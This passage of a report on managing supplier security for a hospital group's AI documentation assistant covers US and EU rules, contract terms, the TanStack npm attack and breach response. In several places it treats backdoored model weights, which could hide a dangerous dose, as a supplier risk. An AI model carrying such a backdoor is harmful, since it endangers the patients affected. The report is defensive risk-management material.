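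The act requires the department to build the framework on existing ones, including CMMC, as far as feasible. That made sense when Congress passed the act, but CMMC's future is now uncertain. If the department ends outside audits permanently, the AI framework will need another way to check suppliers, or it will depend on self-assessments that have proved unreliable. Suppliers would also find it much harder to check their own models for backdoors than to check whether staff use two-factor login.

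Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the framework itself has no deadline. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the department owed congressional committees a progress update. It is unclear whether the department met that date, and section 1513 doesn't require anyone to publish the update. Binding requirements for AI suppliers are unlikely soon, since Congress ordered the framework that became CMMC in the 2020 act and it only reached contracts in November 2025.

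### Bans on named AI companies

The same act also excludes some suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1532 bars the department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. The ban also covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The secretary can grant exceptions case by case for research, testing and some national security work. Section 6604 calls for guidelines to remove DeepSeek from the systems of US intelligence agencies.

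A ban like this can be difficult to check because anybody can download and fine-tune the model weights DeepSeek has published, and the developer of a derived model may not disclose which model it is based on. A contractor that uses downloaded models should therefore record where each one came from and ask its suppliers to do the same.

### The GSA's terms for buying AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, issued standard AI terms at the end of September 2026. It did so through a *class deviation*, a change to its purchasing policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the terms took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use them earlier and may also add them to existing contracts.

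The terms bind companies that sell AI to the government, including document and office software with AI features. They generally don't cover AI that a contractor uses internally. The main contractor has several duties towards the government:

- It must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and it remains responsible for carrying out the terms.
- It must pass the terms on to subcontractors that handle government data.
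- It can let hosting, support, security and maintenance companies see that data only as far as the contract requires.
- It must report within seven days any material change that noticeably weakens a model's safeguards, makes its answers worse or makes them more biased.

The government can run automated tests on a model and suspend its use at any time.

GSA changed the terms after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer. The June draft passed duties to subcontractors according to their role, but the final version does so according to who handles the data, as the chip maker Nvidia had suggested. GSA mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and a ban on building partisan judgements into models. Contractors must now make reasonable efforts to have their models answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor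 now owes no more than 25 per cent of the affected order for decommissioning costs.

Tying duties to data makes the terms easier for suppliers to follow, but it exempts suppliers that never handle the data. The publisher of the hospital group's small checking model never sees the patients' notes, so it would have no duties, even though a backdoor in the model's weights could hide a dangerous dose. The main contractor would have to find any such backdoor through its own vetting.

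Under the terms, a contractor doesn't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to the makers of fully open models, which are released with their code and training data as well as their weights. The exception doesn't cover models released with only their weights. This distinction is sensible in principle, since outsiders can examine a fully open model more thoroughly, but most popular downloadable models don't qualify.

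The seven-day notice would help with hosted models that change without warning. But a notice can arrive a week after the change, and the supplier decides whether the change is big enough to report. An agency would still need regular tests like the hospital's 400 consultations.

### When the government excludes a supplier

A maturity test measures how well a supplier protects itself, and a supplier that fails can improve and try again. Exclusion as a *supply chain risk* depends on whether the government can trust the supplier at all. US law lets the defence secretary keep a company out of contracts for sensitive systems if an adversary might use its products to sabotage, spy on or disrupt those systems. Even a top score on a maturity test doesn't end the exclusion, because the concern is usually who controls the company, such as a hostile government.

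In 2026 the department used this power against Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic's terms did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses. Talks broke down in late February, and the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

The department argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out, and that a company able to restrict or alter its model might interfere with an operation. A buyer can reasonably refuse a product on those grounds. Anthropic replies that the department could have chosen another supplier. It argues that the law targets sabotage by adversaries, not disagreements over contract terms, and that the designation punished it for its views.

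Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. As of April, Anthropic was therefore shut out of defence contracts but could still sell to other agencies. Both rulings were interim, so a defence contractor that uses Claude should check which orders are in force before it bids.

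Whoever wins, the designation is poor evidence about Anthropic's security, because the dispute was about permitted uses. According to The Next Web, intelligence agencies kept using Claude after the blacklisting, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the software was dangerous. The hospital group should not lower its rating of a model host because of such a designation. It should still plan for the practical effects, because a supplier can suddenly lose customers or partners for reasons that nobody would have predicted from an audit.

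### The European Union's three laws

A small firm can avoid US defence rules such as CMMC by giving up defence contracts. The European Union relies more on laws that apply whoever the customer is, so the same firm can avoid the EU's product rules only by not selling in the EU.

| Law | Whom it binds | Dates | What it asks of a deployer's suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as health, energy and cloud computing | Countries had to apply it from 18 October 2024, and many were late | Security good enough to satisfy customers that the law covers |
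| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers and sellers of connected hardware and software | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 | Secure design, a bill of materials and security updates |
| AI Act | Developers and deployers of AI | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Documents about models and, for high-risk systems, protection against tampering |

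If the hospital group were in the EU, NIS2 would probably cover it as a healthcare provider. It would have to manage the risks from its direct vendors, taking into account each vendor's weaknesses and how securely it develops its products. The law doesn't require vendors to hold a particular certificate, so the group would have to decide what to ask for and write it into its contracts. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

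The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027 they will also have to check the outside components they use, including open-source ones, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The update requirement would help owners of network equipment whose makers stop fixing it early.

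The act requires a software bill of materials, but the list only has to cover top-level dependencies, and the maker doesn't have to give it to customers. A deployer that wants the fuller list described in CISA's 2026 guidance still has to ask for it. The act also largely leaves out free software that nobody sells and many services that run entirely online. A company that sold the hospital a gateway would be covered, but a volunteer who wrote one of the gateway's libraries would not, and the model host might not be either.

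The Cyber Resilience Act lets makers of most products assess themselves but requires an outside assessment for firewalls and some other sensitive products. The EU could therefore face the same shortage of assessors as CMMC, but for a much smaller share of companies. For all other products, the EU accepts the same weakness of self-assessment, which is that a careless manufacturer can declare that its own product complies.

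The AI Act's duties take effect in stages. Developers of general-purpose models must already give documentation to companies that build on those models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack. The rules for high-risk systems require protection against poisoned data and tampered models, and written agreements with the suppliers of important components. For uses such as recruitment, these rules were due on 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

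Until then, a European deployer has little legal help in finding out whether a supplier has tested a model for backdoors. It can ask for the documentation that developers of general-purpose models already owe their business customers, but anything further depends on what the supplier will agree to by contract.

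## Contracts, monitoring and replacing a supplier

A supplier can pass every check before the hospital group signs and then let its security slip, as LiteLLM did when it relaxed its approval rule for releases. A contract can require the supplier to keep its security at the level it had when it was chosen. The group still has to notice when the supplier falls short, and it needs an alternative supplier in case it decides to switch.

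### Contract terms and their limits

The table lists the usual terms and their main weaknesses.

| Term | What the hospital can do with it | Weakness with a much larger supplier | Weakness two tiers away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notice within 24 hours | Cancel keys before a thief uses them | The supplier decides what counts as a breach | The direct vendor may hear late, or never |
| Audit rights | Inspect a control of its choice | The supplier offers its SOC 2 report instead | The hospital has no right to inspect |
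| Notice of changed models or subprocessors | Test the change, object or leave | Objecting often means cancelling the service | A supplier that handles no personal data may appear on no list |
| Patch deadlines | Demand a fix by a set date | Standard terms promise only "reasonable" speed | The direct vendor may be unable to fix somebody else's code |
| Flow-down | Extend its terms to subcontractors | The supplier won't reopen its own contracts for one customer | Each company in between may weaken the terms |
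| Liability | Recover some of its losses | A cap, often about a year's fees | The hospital usually has no contract to sue under |
| Return or deletion of data | Move its records and leave no copies behind | The standard export may omit attachments or history | Copies may survive in a subcontractor's backups |

None of these terms directly protects the maturity level. To protect it, the group can attach its level 3 descriptions to the contract with bidder B, the gateway company that met the group's minimums. B would have to tell the group within two working days if any description stopped being true, and the group could end the contract if B didn't fix the problem within 30 days. Few companies would report a shortcut that lasted a week, so the group should also repeat one of its original demonstrations each year, at short notice.

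A flow-down term is less likely to reach companies further down the supply chain. If each company passes the term on intact 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the third company only about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51). Some buyers, such as the GSA with its AI terms, don't try to reach every company. Flow-down also stops at open-source projects, because they don't sign contracts. For open-source software, the group should instead require the direct vendor to pin versions, delay ordinary updates and keep a list of what it uses.

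Liability terms rarely cover the whole loss. B charges $52,000 a year, so if its liability is capped at one year's fees, it would pay about a tenth of the cost of a $500,000 breach. The group can ask for a higher cap for data breaches. It can also ask for proof that B has insurance, because a small company may not have the money to pay. A large model host will probably refuse to change its cap. The group could try to negotiate jointly with other hospitals, but it can take precautions, such as sending the host less data, without the host's agreement.

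### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attacker never stole an npm password or token.

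The attack began a day earlier, when the attacker copied one of TanStack's repositories and proposed a harmless-looking change to the original. TanStack used `pull_request_target`, the GitHub setting that PyPI advises projects to avoid, so its systems ran code from the proposal with raised permissions. That code put malicious files into a *cache*, a store of files that build jobs reuse to save time. When the maintainers accepted unrelated changes, the release job loaded the poisoned cache and the malware ran during testing. The malware then used the job's permission to obtain short-lived publishing credentials.

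Anyone who installed an affected package also ran the malware, which collected cloud keys and other credentials. The malware then tried to publish infected versions of any packages the victim maintained. By the next day it had spread to at least 169 packages, as NewMaxx (2026) reports in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*. The malicious releases carried SLSA attestations because they came from the genuine pipeline.

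Outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that the malware might have stayed hidden much longer if it hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI disclosed two days later that the malware had reached two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to customers' data or changes to its software, and that the attacker took only "limited credential material".

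The repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI replaced them, as F5 did with its signing keys, and told Mac users to update their apps. It delayed cancelling the old Mac certificate because cancelling it immediately could have stopped genuine apps from opening. In the meantime, it arranged for macOS to block, by default, any fake app newly signed with that certificate.

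After an earlier incident involving Axios, another JavaScript package, OpenAI had begun setting its computers to refuse very new releases. The setting would have prevented the download, but the two devices had not yet received it. In April, OpenAI could truthfully have told a customer that it delayed updates, even though these devices lacked the setting. A customer would learn more by asking what share of devices has it.

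| Subject | What OpenAI reported | What customers could not verify | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | The malware affected two | Whether the search would have found others | How many devices OpenAI searched, and how |
| Credentials | It replaced all those in the affected repositories and saw no misuse | What the stolen ones could open | The types stolen, and when each stopped working |
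| Customers' data | No evidence of access | Whether the logs would have shown access | Which logs OpenAI checked, and how far back they go |
| Signing certificates | Exposed, with no sign of misuse | Whether the attacker copied them | The results of its check for fake apps |
| Investigation | An outside firm helped | Who the firm was and what it concluded | Its name and a signed summary |
| Update delay | Missing from the two devices | How many other devices lacked it | The share of devices that have it now |

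OpenAI deserves credit for publishing quickly and admitting the missing setting, but a statement made after two days can easily be wrong. Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company also hit by the attack, believed in May that it had replaced every exposed credential, but it had missed one. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), an intruder used that credential to copy all the company's repositories and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay.

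Grafana's review is a good model for the evidence a customer should request. It includes a timeline in hours and minutes, and names Mandiant as the outside investigator. Mandiant had access to Grafana's logs and found no tampering with the code that users receive. Grafana hired Mandiant, so the investigation isn't fully independent, but a named firm risks its reputation if its findings prove wrong.

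The timeline also shows why the wording of a breach-notice term matters. The malware first ran at Grafana at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, and the intruder began copying repositories on 14 May. Grafana confirmed the break-in at 17:39 on 16 May. A term requiring notice within 24 hours of confirmation would have let Grafana wait until 17 May, three days after the copying began. A term covering any exposure of the supplier's credentials would have required a warning several days earlier. A term limited to customers' production data would never have applied, because Grafana found no access to such data.

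The supplier's evidence covers only the supplier's side. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, argues that a deployer must also document what the incident meant for its own systems, though not every supplier incident is legally a serious one under the AI Act. If OpenAI were the hospital group's model host, the group should keep:

- a dated copy of each statement, since OpenAI's notice gives 12 June as the deadline for updating Mac apps while Sharma gives 26 June
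- a list of its Macs with OpenAI's apps, and the date each one received the update
- the results of searching its own computers for the 42 packages
- a record of how its OpenAI keys were in use from 11 May onwards
- a note of who decided whether to keep using the service, and why

A month later the group should ask OpenAI whether any of its early findings have changed.

### Monitoring between reviews

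An annual review would have missed most of the events in these cases. The group should therefore reassess a supplier whenever something important changes, but it usually needs to recheck only what the change affects.

| Event | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| A breach at the supplier or one of its own suppliers | Exposed credentials, and the practice that failed |
| A new owner or subprocessor | Who can read the data, and any conflict of interest |
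| A new model version | Results on the 400 invented consultations |
| A relaxed security rule or a missed patch deadline | The maturity level for that practice |
| A qualified audit opinion or a lapsed certificate | The controls that failed |
| The hospital gives the system more access or power | The supplier's place in the ranking |
| Money trouble, or the loss of key security staff | The plan for leaving |

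One named person should watch for these events for each major supplier. Much of the information is free, including subprocessor announcements, security advisories and news reports. If an event looks serious, the group can stop sending data while it investigates, as Meta did with Mercor.

### Patch deadlines when flaws double

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with AI's help.

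Attackers use very few of these flaws. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 and knew of attacks on 1,363, about 1.4 per cent (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The share has stayed roughly constant, so the number under attack has risen with the total. Cisco's researchers, however, found that published flaws rose 105 per cent in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose only 37 per cent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

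Suppose the hospital's database vendor can fix 20 flaws a month and reports rise from 20 a month to 40. After a year it has 240 unfixed flaws. If it fixes them in order of arrival, it will take another year to reach the newest. At VulnCheck's rate, attackers would use about seven of the year's 480 flaws. The vendor could easily fix those seven on time, but it can't be sure in advance which ones they will be.

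Severity scores leave too many flaws to fix urgently. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws by Cisco's count. Microsoft rated 85 of them critical, and attackers had already used only one of the 1,415. A contract that set the same short deadline for every critical flaw would make the supplier's engineers spend most of their time on flaws that nobody was attacking.

In June CISA gave US civilian agencies a better way to set deadlines for fixing security flaws. They must check whether outsiders can reach the system over the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or full control. Depending on the answers, agencies have three days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade to fix the flaw, as 陳 (2026) reports in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*. Deadlines for flaws already under attack had mostly been 14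 to 21 days. The new rule doesn't bind private companies, but insurers may adopt it as a benchmark, according to Rosanes (2026) in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*.

Agencies can also meet the three-day deadline by disabling the product or taking it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). A hospital should include this option in its contracts. Otherwise a supplier might rush to install an unexamined release, which is how the TanStack malware spread. The option also helps when no fix exists yet. Since October, the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used in many products, have handled reports of minor flaws in public, so attackers can read about them before a fix is ready.

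A three-day deadline may still be too long. In November VulnCheck put deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, free software for patient records, on the internet to see who would attack them. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attacks began within a day of the new flaws receiving official numbers. VulnCheck recorded 1,053 attacks in under three weeks. One attacker stole the database password and planted a test file for running commands in less than four minutes. None of the flaws was in CISA's catalogue, so the shortest deadline in a contract that relied only on the catalogue would not have applied.

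Although VulnCheck sells this kind of intelligence, and attacks on decoys don't show how many clinics lost data, they do show that a contract should accept other credible evidence of attacks. For any system that holds patient records and can be reached from the internet, the group could require the vendor to restrict access within 24 hours of such evidence and install a fix within three days of its release.

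Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit published flaws differ widely. VulnCheck reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Carrier Management (2026) quotes the security company Recorded Future as saying that the average fell from 72 hours to 24. The companies probably studied different sets of flaws. A vendor that planned around the 80-day median would be late for half the flaws that attackers use, so the 24-hour figure is safer for systems on the internet.

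Many organisations couldn't meet such deadlines today. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites Verizon's annual breach report, in which organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue. Before signing, the group should ask each supplier how quickly it fixed its last five urgent flaws. A supplier that took months is unlikely to keep a promise to fix them in three days.

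### A breach at the gateway company

Suppose the hospital group now runs B's gateway. At 18:00 on Monday its engineers install an urgent security update, which is exempt from the usual three-day delay. At 09:00 on Tuesday B emails to say that an attacker published the update and that it steals passwords.

The engineer on duty calls B on the number in the contract, as criminals also send fake breach notices. By 09:15 the engineer has disconnected the gateway's machine from the network but left it running, because its memory may contain evidence. The doctors go back to typing their notes. This works only if the engineer is allowed to disconnect a supplier without waiting for a meeting.

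The group should next copy the machine's disk and memory and look for the same version on other machines. It should do this before cancelling the stolen passwords, because NewMaxx reports that the TanStack malware could wipe a machine when somebody revoked a token it had stolen. Disconnecting and copying the gateway should take less than an hour. If searching the other machines would take much longer, the group should cancel the passwords before the search is finished, because it can restore a wiped machine from a backup but can't get stolen records back.

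At about 10:00 the engineers start using a clean computer to replace credentials. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket told TanStack's victims to replace the tokens that can publish packages or change code first, then cloud keys. The hospital's gateway publishes nothing, so the engineers start with the password for patient records and the administrators' accounts, then replace the key to the model host. They check that each old credential no longer works. Grafana took about 30 hours after confirming its break-in to deal with the last credential the intruder might have reached, so a hospital without a list of credentials ready could need longer.

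By mid-afternoon the group has to work out what the attacker could have seen. The malicious version ran for 15 and a quarter hours. If the assistant wrote 600 drafts in that time, the group should assume that all 600 are exposed, along with every record the gateway's password could open. The database's logs may show that the gateway fetched only a few hundred records, and the firewall's logs may show that nothing went to an unknown address. If the logs are missing, the group has to keep assuming that all the drafts and records are exposed.

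On Wednesday the group prepares its notices. Under European data protection law, it would normally have 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell the regulator, so its deadline is Friday morning. It can send what it knows and add details later. US health privacy law allows up to 60 days to tell patients, but forbids unreasonable delay. The group should also call its insurer early, because some policies pay only for investigators the insurer has approved.

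The group then decides whether to restore the gateway or switch to another. To restore it, the engineers rebuild the machine, install an older version identified by its hash and run the 400 invented consultations. They should reconnect only after B has explained how the attacker got in and shown that the same route no longer works. This may take more than a week. Grafana, for example, froze all but critical code changes on 18 May and began to lift the freeze on 26 May. Meanwhile, the notes software could call the model host directly if the engineers had tested the connection beforehand.

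### Keeping an alternative ready

A second source is most useful if the hospital has tried it. The group could sign a contract with another model host and send it the 400 consultations every month, but send real notes only if the first host failed. This avoids the extra exposure of using both hosts every day. The second host must meet the same minimum levels as the first, or the hospital could move its patients' data somewhere less secure during a crisis.

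Suppose this arrangement costs $16,000 a year in fees and staff time. Without it, finding and testing a new host takes 28 days. With it, switching takes one day. If the group has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its host for that long, the arrangement saves an average of 0.05 × 27 = 1.35 days a year. It therefore pays for itself if a day without the assistant costs more than:

$16,000 ÷ 1.35 ≈ $11,900

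If the assistant saves 300 doctors half an hour a day and their time is worth $100 an hour, a day without it costs $15,000, which is enough to justify paying for the second host. With 150 doctors, the loss would be $7,500 and a written plan would be enough.

The group can't keep a second database vendor ready in the same way, because moving the records takes a year or more. Instead, it can run an *exit test* once or twice a year. The engineers export the records in a standard format, load them into a separate system and compare a sample with the originals. If 2 per cent of records lose something in the export, such as a scanned letter or an old allergy, a careful check of 200 records has about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.98^200). The group should run the test on its own machines and protect the copy as carefully as the live records. If it keeps a recent read-only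 copy, doctors can still look up medicines and allergies during an outage.

The contract has to allow enough time for the move. If the vendor can end the service with 90 days' notice, the hospitals will be without a replacement for months, even if the export works perfectly. The group should ask for at least 18 months of continued service at the existing price, including security updates. A bankrupt vendor may be unable to honour this, so some buyers pay a third party to hold the vendor's source code and release it if the vendor fails, but a hospital would also need engineers who could run it.

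The group can buy a second network connection from another company. It should ask both companies for maps of their cables, since two suppliers often rent space in the same underground duct, where one digger can cut both lines. The engineers should then unplug the main connection on a quiet night and check whether the wards can still open their records.
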